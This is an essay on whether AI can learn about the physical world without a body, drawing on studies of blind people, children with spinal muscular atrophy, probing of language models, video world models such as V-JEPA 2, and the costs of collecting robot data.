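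A machine that learns only from recorded video is roughly like the kitten that was carried in Held and Hein's experiment. It may need to act, though perhaps only briefly, before it can use what it sees to steer a body. Held and Hein tested where kittens put their feet, so their results are evidence about physical tasks but little evidence about reasoning.

### What blind people know about sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He argued that a blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might still take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture (Kim, 2019).

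In a study published in 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who began to use "look", "see" and words such as "green" at about the same age as sighted children. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. So when "look" referred to something she did, it meant exploring by touch. But by the age of four she knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that only eyes can detect it.

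Blind adults make fine distinctions between the meanings of visual words. Bedny (2019) quotes a blind speaker who explained that noticing something means understanding it as well as seeing it, and that you could sit on a rocking chair without noticing its colour. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults give almost indistinguishable answers when asked how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning.

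In a 2021 study, the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her group at Johns Hopkins University asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults about colour, to test whether blind people only memorize how others use colour words. Both groups judged that two bananas were likely to be the same colour and understood why, the National Eye Institute (2021) reports. They also made similar colour predictions for objects that were new to them, based only on the kind of object, as Barratt describes. A memorized list of colours wouldn't have helped with these objects, because nobody had mentioned them before.

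In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues investigated how blind people do this. They asked 19 adults who were born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Half of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half don't, such as an instruction manual. The average correlation with the answers of a separate sighted group was 0.72 for a sighted person and 0.59 for a blind person, where 1 would mean that they ranked the objects identically.

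Both groups assigned more colours to objects whose makers had a reason to use them. To explain their answers, sighted people tended to recall things they owned, while blind people reasoned about purpose, for example that fairy tales are for children and colours catch a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people work out how things look from their understanding of what the things are for.

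This knowledge has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people both knew that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind people could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found that blind and sighted people shared most of their knowledge but differed in the details, especially for animals, which people rarely handle.

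Words and touch can also only partly prepare someone for a new sense. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognize them by sight if suddenly able to see. Centuries later, Held helped test this with five children aged 8 to 17 after doctors had restored their sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes how the children could tell objects apart by looking but at first couldn't match what they saw to what they had felt. Like the riding kittens, they needed some experience to connect two abilities that each worked separately.

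### Children who have never walked

There is good evidence that moving around helps ordinary infants understand space. In a standard test, an adult hides a toy in one place several times and then somewhere else while the infant watches. Young infants often keep searching in the first hiding place. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* cites a study of infants aged eight and a half months. Of those who had crawled or used a baby-walker for at least nine weeks, 76% searched in the right place, compared with 13% of those who had never moved around by themselves.

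This advantage may only be a head start. Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, provide a stronger test. Those with type 2 can sit, but cannot crawl or walk. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, review three experiments with two- and three-year-olds who had this form and had never driven a powered wheelchair either:

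- Twelve children searched for an object under one of several cups after the experimenter turned the tray by 180 degrees. They did as well as healthy children of the same age.
- Fourteen children tracked an object as it moved out of sight between three hiding places, and did better than healthy children.
- Twelve French-speaking children understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did. They were better at producing them, particularly "in front of" and "behind".

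Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around by oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for developing these skills. They suggest that the children watched more carefully, or used language to get adults to move things for them. The experiments were small, though, and the children could reach for the hidden objects, so they had at least used their hands.

Children with SMA type 1 never sit without support, and the most severely ill never learn to hold up their heads. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 of them aged 3 to 11, including ten without head control. The children took Raven's matrices, a test in which they had to choose which of six pieces completes a pattern. The examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child signalled yes or no, sometimes with only an eyebrow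 or eye movement. The median IQ was 120, and the children without head control scored as well as the others.

A score of 120 is probably too high for such children in general, because the study included only those who had a reliable signal for yes and no and were well enough for a long test. An examiner who knows the answer and has to interpret eyebrow movements might also give it away by accident. Still, the children's true scores would have to be far lower than those reported to show that thinking depends on handling things.

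Later results are less encouraging. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and found that general intelligence was mostly normal in types 2 and 3, with some weaknesses in working memory and processing speed. Results for type 1 varied widely. In one group of 20 children who had received modern treatments, 11 scored below 85, where 100 is average. In an older eye-tracking study, which required no hand movements, children with type 1 were slower and less accurate than healthy children at matching pairs.

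Gnazzo and colleagues give three possible explanations for the low scores. The disease may affect thinking directly, because the protein these children lack also acts in the brain. Many tests require speech or movement. The children also have fewer chances to explore. Only the third explanation would support the view that a mind needs a body to develop, and existing studies cannot separate it from the other two.

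Hand skills may matter more for cognitive development than overall motor strength. Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, tested 32 treated toddlers with type 1. Children with better hand skills had higher cognitive scores, with a correlation of 0.65, while overall motor strength was not significantly related to those scores. This fits the idea that children learn by handling objects. But toddlers also show much of what they know by handling objects, so poor hand skills could lower their cognitive scores, and a difference in the brain could affect both hand skills and cognition.

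Brain damage also complicates a study that seems to show that bodily movement matters for spatial thinking. In *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability*, Farran, Critten and colleagues (2021) found that wheelchair users were worse at mentally rotating pictures than their general ability predicted. However, 33 of the 34 had cerebral palsy, which results from early brain damage. On the other spatial tasks, physical disability seemed to add little to the effect of the children's learning difficulties.

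### Helen Keller

People have cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, in arguments about AI since 1950, when Turing imagined teaching a "child machine" that had no legs and possibly no eyes. He thought these limits need not be a major concern, because Keller had shown that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

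By contrast, *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (Thorbecke, 2026) uses Keller's own account to argue that she was connecting a word to a sensation, which a system trained only on text cannot do. Keller felt a "wonderful cool something" as water ran over one hand while her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other.

Both readings are reasonable, because they answer different questions. Turing asked whether a pupil could do without particular limbs and senses, and Keller managed without two of the most important senses. Thorbecke asks whether language alone would have been enough, and her case can't show that it would, because she could touch, smell, taste and walk, and Sullivan taught her by touch.

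The scene at the water pump is also weaker evidence about how language begins than it seems. Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, after she had started to walk and talk. By her own account, she still made a sound for "water" after she had lost her other words. So at the pump she may have been recovering the idea that things have names, helped by what she had learned when she could see and hear.

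### From people to machines

Blind people manage without sight and children with SMA manage with very little movement, but each of the people described here made up for what was missing with something else. Kelli explored with her hands, and the children with SMA watched closely and asked others to act. Their cases therefore don't show that a mind could manage without any senses or movement at all. A language model trained only on text has none of these alternatives. Even Chalmers accepts that a human with no working senses would probably never come to think.

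People also start life with a brain that evolved in animals that moved and sensed. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language instead. That flexibility is inherited too. So the human cases show that an individual can develop a capable mind with limited senses or movement, but not that such a mind could have arisen if its ancestors had never had bodies. An engineer may not need to repeat that history but still has to get its benefits from somewhere, and one possible source is text written by people with bodies.

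In a small direct comparison, Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions about colours to a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023. It also assigned more colours to objects that benefit from them, and its answers correlated at 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted people. It justified an answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen one. On the differences between paired objects, such as the fairy-tale book and the manual, its answers correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23).

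Both people and machines can therefore learn much of what people know about appearance from language. But blind people's estimates were closer to sighted people's than GPT-4's were, even though GPT-4 had learned from far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. Blind people's other senses may have helped, or the brains they were born with, but this experiment doesn't show which.

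## How much of the physical world can be learned from text and video?

The laboratory route can work only if recordings contain most of what a mind needs to know about the physical world. In 2020 two groups of researchers argued that text alone does not. Language models have since answered many of the questions these researchers expected them to fail, and models have learned a good deal of physics from video, but they still make strange mistakes when a situation differs from their training data.

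### Two predictions from 2020

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) defined meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language, such as what the speaker wants to achieve by saying it. A system that learns only to predict text never observes anything outside language, so they concluded that it could not learn meaning, however much text it had.

Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat something vague that B used to say. When a bear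 chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current language models give much better advice about bears. Bender and Koller considered the objection that enough text might solve the problem. They answered that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Their answer underestimated neural networks, which can learn patterns that apply to messages they have never seen.

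Their claim about meaning is harder to test, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, and that it might learn what Java programs do if the programs came with test cases, which state the correct output for a given input. Today's models train on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on the results of running code, so their success doesn't strictly refute the argument. But the argument matters less now, because hardly anyone still builds the kind of system it covers.

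Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made more specific predictions in *Experience Grounds Language*. They ranked what a system could learn from in five levels: small collections of text, the whole written internet, sights and sounds, acting through a real or virtual body, and social life. They expected a system at each level to fail on questions that need a higher one. For example, if someone parks a car in a compact space "because it looked small enough", a model trained only on text would struggle to tell that "it" means the car, but that "it" would mean the space if the sentence said "big enough". Even a model that had watched endless video would probably fail to say whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. Only a system that had handled fruit could fully understand that an orange is like a baseball to hold but like a banana to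 peel and eat.

They also thought that text was reaching diminishing returns. On a word-prediction test called LAMBADA, three models with 1.5 to 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%. A model ten times larger than the biggest of them scored only 8 points higher.

Chatbots now answer questions like these easily. The paper itself may have helped, since it is on the web and so probably in their training data. The examples were also poor tests of what text leaves out, because a writer can explain each one in a sentence or two. Better tests involve examining a model's internals or asking it about things that people rarely write down.

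### Maps and shortcuts

A model's correct answer could come from something like a map of the world or just from a large collection of shortcuts. To look for the map, researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to read a particular fact from the model's internal numbers.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It had no access to a board or the rules. A probe could still read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same network before training. When the researchers changed those numbers to describe a different position, the model's next moves changed to fit it, so the model was using its record of the board to choose moves. A year later, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used simple probes to estimate the latitude and longitude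 of real places from the internal numbers of Llama 2, a language model trained on text.

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, disputes how much the Othello result shows. The moves in an Othello game determine the whole board, but nobody has shown that descriptions in words determine the state of the physical world. People can play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. Spiegel also cites an analysis which found that the Othello model relied on rules that don't hold in every game. One was that the square B4 is empty if it does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. He concludes that language models probably learn "bags of heuristics" (rules of thumb) because these predict the next token well enough and are easier to learn than a model of the world.

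Keyon Vafa and colleagues have found good evidence for this view. In 2024 they trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. It almost always produced valid routes, but when they reconstructed the street map its answers implied, the map included impossible streets, some of which ran over others. When they closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 they trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the planets' positions accurately. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

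The Othello and taxi results don't contradict each other, because a model that relies on a collection of rules can reconstruct an Othello board and still fail to find a route around a closed road. The taxi model's failure matters for strong AI because people who know a city can usually find their way around an obstacle. But the model was small and had learned from only one kind of data. A large model learns from maps, travel guides and geometry as well as routes. Shortcuts that work for one of these may fail on the others, which creates pressure during training to replace them with something more general.

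### Words for what people feel and do

People seldom describe what everyone already knows from having a body, so text should be worst at conveying that knowledge. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains how to test whether that matters by comparing a system that has grounding with one that doesn't. If they show no measurable difference on a task, there is little reason to think that grounding affects it.

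*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measured how strongly people connect a word's meaning with a sense, such as smell, or with moving a part of the body, such as the hand. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, according to PolyU, the Hong Kong university that led the study.

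The models resembled people most on features unrelated to the body, less on sensory features and least on features related to movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this as a new way to separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses and movement contribute. These contributions are hard to separate in people because nearly everyone learns from language, the senses and movement together.

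The gap may exist partly because models know more than their ratings show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' performance. If a model needs only a few examples, it may have already learned much of the relevant information from text, but not how people use the rating scale. A low score is also weak evidence of poor reasoning, since blind people reason perfectly well even though their knowledge of animals and colours differs in some details from sighted people's.

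### How a model learns physics by watching

Video contains much of what text leaves out, such as how a towel folds or how far a cup can tilt before it falls. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper co-written by Yann LeCun, gives the clearest account of how a model can learn from video. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", LeCun's proposal for predicting an abstract description of a scene instead of every pixel.

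The team first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, mostly from YouTube, and a million photographs. No one had to describe what the videos showed for this stage. The training program cut each clip into small blocks, 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hid some of them. A network called the encoder turned the visible blocks into lists of numbers, and another network, the predictor, used these to estimate the numbers for the hidden blocks. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computed the correct numbers from the complete clip. Training reduced the total difference between the estimates and the correct numbers.

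The copy changes slowly because, if training could adjust both sides freely, the networks could reach a perfect score by giving every block the same numbers, and they would learn nothing. To fill in a hidden block that contains a rolling ball, the model needs the ball's earlier position and direction, but not the position of every blade of grass behind it.

At this point V-JEPA 2 could predict what was missing from a video, but not what would happen if a robot moved its arm to the left. So the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had operated remotely. Seven numbers accompanied each frame: three for the position of the gripper, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next counted as the action. The predictor learned to predict the description of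 the next frame from the current frame, the state of the arm and the action. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no labels showing which ones had failed or what the operators had been trying to do.

The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, could then plan. The team gave it a photograph of the desired result, and a planning program scored each possible action by this distance:

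distance = ‖P(action, arm state, current image) − goal image‖

Here P is the predictor, each image stands for the encoder's description of it, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The program sampled 800 random actions, kept those with the smallest distances, sampled another 800 close to the best ones, and repeated this for ten rounds. The robot carried out the best action, the camera took a new picture, and the planning began again. Each action took about 16 seconds to plan.

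Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on over a million robot recordings to copy human demonstrations. Each figure below is the average of the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
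| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC, trained mostly on YouTube videos of people, beat Octo, which was trained on far more robot data. However, Octo imitates and V-JEPA 2-AC plans, so the difference may come partly from planning rather than video. For the pick-and-place tasks, the team had to supply photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the final one. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model had to infer from the picture alone which direction was "left" for the arm. Longer plans remained difficult, since small prediction errors add up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their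 length.

Like the kittens that rode in a gondola and could not place their paws, V-JEPA 2 needed some data about actions before it could use what it had seen. It did not need much, though, and the data was recorded, so the model never controlled an arm during training. If a recording of someone else's movements is enough, an AI may need to learn how actions change the world but not need a body of its own to do so.

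### Do video generators obey physical laws?

Video generators such as Google's Veo learn to produce the pixels themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he was surprised by how well Veo 3 handled liquids, materials and lighting. He would once have expected an AI to need to act in the world, for example as a robot, to learn intuitive physics, but Veo 3 seemed to have learned some of it from passive watching.

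Controlled tests have given worse results, though the best-known ones used earlier or smaller models. Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes, so they knew which physical laws applied and what the training data contained. The generated videos were nearly perfect when speeds and sizes fell within the range of the training data, but wrong outside it, and larger models did not fix this. In one experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. Given a new video that began with a blue ball, the model turned the ball into a blue square. It had matched the scene to the most similar training example, mainly by colour, instead of learning that moving objects keep their shape.

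Another test, Physics-IQ, used 396 real videos of events such as collisions and flowing liquids. Saman Motamed and colleagues (2025) showed each generator the start of each video and compared its continuation with the real one. A score of 100% meant the continuation matched the real video as closely as a second recording of the same event would. The best generator scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora produced some of the most realistic-looking videos but scored 10%, so looking realistic is poor evidence that a video's physics is correct.

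These scores date from before Veo 3, and generators have improved a great deal since. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the results of robot-control programs tested inside the company's own video model and their results on real robots. This is evidence that the model is physically accurate enough to be useful, at least for those robots and tasks. But the correlation mainly shows that programs that did better in the video model also did better in reality. The model could still get the physics wrong in a way that affected every program equally.

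### From web video to robot control

Runway, best known for its video generators, has also tested whether ordinary video can replace expensive robot data in pretraining. Its Praxis-1 model predicts upcoming video frames and a robot's movements together. The company pretrained one version on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, then trained both further on robot control and measured how far from the target each placed an object. With 1,000 hours of pretraining video, the average error was 16.1 cm for the web-video version and 16.0 cm for the robot-video version, well within the margin of error.

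So for pretraining, a video of a person cooking may be about as useful as a video of a robot, which is good news for the laboratory route. Runway concludes that progress now depends on how much general video a model can learn from, but by the company's own numbers this progress looks slow. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, points out that going from 10 to 1,000 hours cut the error only from about 18 cm to about 16 cm, which is still enough to miss most plates. Similarly, when Assran and colleagues increased V-JEPA 2's training collection from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, its average score on six recognition tests rose by only one percentage point.

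The full model, Praxis-1, is more capable than the one in that comparison. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks from the chipmaker Nvidia. FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9%, Nvidia's Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5, a vision-language-action model, 28.0%. Chance could explain Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action, but its lead over π0.5 is too large for that. After further training on data from a Google robot that was new to it, Praxis-1 scored 80.0% on another benchmark, SimplerEnv, compared with 52.4% for the program Google originally built for that robot.

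The robotics company Noble Machines also gave Praxis-1 half an hour of examples of handling warehouse planks. The model then cleared a disordered pile in six out of ten attempts, according to O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*. O'Shei doubts whether such models will cope when an unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong. The doubt is reasonable because a camera can't measure friction or pressure, and a plank that sticks looks just like one that slides until the robot pulls it.

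### LeCun's case against predicting symbols

LeCun argues that a system which learns by predicting discrete symbols, as language models do, will not reach even an animal's understanding of the physical world. The difficulty is greatest with video, where a model that must predict every pixel will either blur the possible futures together or use much of its capacity on details nobody could predict. He is now pursuing an alternative at AMI Labs, the kind of abstract prediction behind V-JEPA 2. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant".

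The best evidence for his view is a test in which Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator. They trained both models on the same robot recordings and used the same planning method. V-JEPA 2-AC chose each action in 16 seconds, while Cosmos needed four minutes, so a single pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos took over an hour. Cosmos never moved the cup or the box to the right place, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. But as far as the team knew, no one had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before, and V-JEPA 2-AC could consider ten times as many actions in each round because it was faster.

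Later systems suggest that predicting pictures can work. Praxis-1 predicts pictures and controls several kinds of robot. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a humanoid robot whose model generates a video of the task and then derives the movements from it. Using discrete symbols seems to be workable too. The top scorer on Physics-IQ, Google's VideoPoet, is built like a language model and predicts video as a sequence of discrete tokens, although it had the advantage of seeing several opening frames when some of its rivals saw only one.

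A model that leaves out detail can also leave out something important. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports that JEPA world models can have a blind spot for velocity. A still picture of a ball doesn't show how fast it is rolling, so a model that describes each frame separately can easily lose that information. The problem appeared in officially released models, and describing position and motion separately fixed it and improved planning. A standard JEPA predictor also gives a single answer when the outcome is uncertain, such as whether a cup on the edge of a table will fall. A version that can represent several possible futures has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

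LeCun may be right that abstract prediction is more efficient, but his argument supports the robot route less than people sometimes assume. He objects to learning mainly from text, and V-JEPA 2 learned almost entirely from recorded video. If his approach produces strong AI, it could do so in a laboratory, without a body.

### Spiegel's case against combining the senses

Spiegel thinks adding video to language models won't be enough. Developers often train separate networks for text, images and actions, then join them by translating everything into a shared numerical code. In his view, this cuts connections that should exist from the start. A picture has many correct captions, and a robot can follow one instruction with many different movements, so a shared code can't capture everything that matters. Each network has to fill in the rest separately, and the results may not agree. Spiegel would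 prefer one system for perceiving text, images and video, and another for writing, handling objects and moving around, with both learning through interaction.

V-JEPA 2 provides some evidence against him. Its video encoder learned without any language, and when Assran and colleagues later connected it to a language model, the combined system set records for its size on several tests of questions about videos, including 84.0% on PerceptionTest. It did much worse on tests designed to prevent shortcuts. On one of these, MVP, a model gets credit only if it answers the same question correctly about two almost identical videos with different answers. The system scored 44.5%, compared with 25% for guessing and about 93% for people. It dates from 2025 and is small by current standards, but this pattern fits Spiegel's suspicion that connected networks can seem to understand more than they do.

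Part of his disagreement with other researchers is about definitions. He thinks a true AGI must be able to repair a car or untie a knot, which requires more than reasoning about cars and knots. His proposal is closer to current practice than it sounds, since Praxis-1 already predicts video and movement in one network. His more practical objection is that scaling worked for text and images because people had already produced enormous amounts of both, while nothing comparable exists for bodily experience. For moving cups and boxes around a table, 62 hours of it was enough for V-JEPA 2, but nobody knows how many hours a plumber's skills would take.

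## How much experience can each setting supply?

Nobody knows how much experience a machine would need to match people, but it is possible to work out roughly how much each route can supply. For robots and simulated agents, the calculation is:

experience per day = number of learners × speed relative to real time × hours run per day

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day. Robots can't run faster than real time, so the fleet gathers 160,000 hours of experience a day, or about 18 years. If the company instead ran 10,000 simulated robots around the clock at 100 times real speed, it would gather 24 million hours a day, or about 2,700 years.

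Text is different because people have already written it. Reading 15 trillion tokens nonstop at 250 words a minute would take a person about 86,000 years, if a token is three-quarters of a word. The robot fleet would take almost 13 years to gather that many hours of experience, and the simulations about a month. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the biggest models now train on even more text, tens of trillions of tokens.

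Real robots supply much less than the example suggests, at least when people have to steer them. The newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates the output of a teleoperation site owned by the Chinese company AgiBot, based on press visits in 2025. One busy station produced about 200 recordings a day of roughly 11 seconds each, or 36 minutes. The average robot in the building produced only 6.6 minutes a day, probably because of repairs, staff shortages and time spent rebuilding scenes. Instead of 18 years of experience a day, a fleet of 10,000 robots would gather about eight months at the busy station's rate, or a month and a half at the average rate.

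Google's robots collected data even more slowly. To train RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, staff steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). If those recordings were as short as AgiBot's, each robot produced about three and a half minutes of data a day.

The number for simulation is more realistic, at least for walking. The robot maker Figure trained a virtual copy of its humanoid to walk and reported getting "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years to control a four-legged robot.

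### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known comparison between robot data and the data behind language models comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), a *Science Robotics* editorial by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's training data would take 100,000 years.

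This is a measure of the problem more than a forecast, because it assumes that collection never speeds up, and collection already has sped up. The startup Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. At that point the company declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data", which seems premature. It later reported half a million hours, or 57 years. That is still about 1,750 times less than 100,000 years, and the total would have to double every year for 11 years to catch up.

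Much of the new data may not come from robots. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) put the world's stock of high-quality data from real robots at a few hundred thousand hours in June 2026, less than Generalist AI alone reports having.

The comparison also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a robot needs as much data as a language model. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot recordings after it had learned from video, though the tasks were simple.

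Goldberg discusses four ways to get more data. The first is teleoperation, which records exactly what the robot's joints do. But each robot needs at least one operator throughout, so a thousand robot-hours take at least a thousand hours of human work. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to record, and that only a fraction of the recordings seem to be useful. With enough money, the method does scale to some extent. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year.

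Another option is to use videos of people. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from flat pictures, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Companies now partly avoid the problem by paying people to wear cameras while they work. Nvidia's Human-1M collection also tracks the wearer's head and hands, so less has to be inferred from the video. According to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026), the company has released 100,000 of the collection's million hours. Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026) reports that the Chinese firm Maniformer has announced a million hours of data that doesn't depend on any particular robot.

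The retailer JD.com is more ambitious. 易 (2026) reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* that it plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people. That is only about 17 hours per person, but together they would supply more than a year and a half of experience every day.

Simulation is much faster than either of these. Goldberg thinks it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

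He prefers to put robots to work and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. The robots drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. To make the robots reliable enough to sell, the company combines learned programs with conventional engineering, such as calculating an arm's path from geometry. It uses the data to improve the robots and help them learn related skills, such as stacking parcels.

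Having robots gather data at work avoids paying people just to produce it, but Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Understanding AI that a robot has to be useful before it can do this, and making it useful takes data. The experience is also narrow, since twenty-two years of sorting parcels teaches a robot very little about kitchens.

| Data | Hours | Years without a break | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
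| Largest open dataset of robots doing tasks | 3,500 | 0.4 | Understanding AI |
| Generalist AI's real-world data | 500,000 | 57 | Generalist AI |
| Maniformer's dataset | 1 million | 114 | Gasgoo |
| JD.com's two-year target | 10 million | 1,140 | 易 |
| Video on YouTube | 310 million | 35,000 | Goldberg |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 880 million | 100,000 | Goldberg |

### Cost, safety and starting again

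Filming people is the cheapest way to record physical work. Scroll.in describes a woman in China who films her housework for six hours a day at 20 yuan, about $3, an hour. A garment worker interviewed by 易 gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera while she sews. Data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Preparing it for training can cost more than its sale price. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed expert who estimated that an hour of data costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare.

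Robot data costs more because a robot loses value every day, even when it produces nothing usable. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* combines operators' wages with the price of a humanoid that lasts three years. A usable hour costs about 740 to 890 yuan at the busy station's rate and about 4,000 to 4,800 yuan at the site's average rate. Such data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so the producers may be losing money. These are rough estimates for one company, and a longer-lived robot would lower them. In the United States, the data company Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour, according to *How to train your robot, over and over*.

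At these prices, and at about 7 yuan to the dollar, filming 100,000 years of work would cost roughly $13 billion. The same amount of teleoperation would cost $90 billion to $600 billion. Investors put $10 billion into robotics in 2026, so the industry could perhaps afford to close Goldberg's gap with cameras, but not with teleoperated robots.

When a physical robot fails, it also has to avoid hurting anyone or breaking itself. Potter mentions accidents in which operators forgot that they were controlling a robot and suddenly moved in a way it couldn't handle. A simulator can restore the scene instantly after a failed attempt, but with a physical robot someone has to put everything back, and some of AgiBot's tasks need a second person just for that.

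The amount of experience matters most for reinforcement learning. Figure's virtual robot made millions of attempts to walk. If we guess that a physical robot would take 30 seconds to fall over and get back into position, a million attempts would take almost a year without a break, and the robot would probably wear out before then.

### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun compares language models with young children and concludes that text is the scarcer resource. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version of his calculation:

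- **Child:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes
- **Language model:** 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bytes

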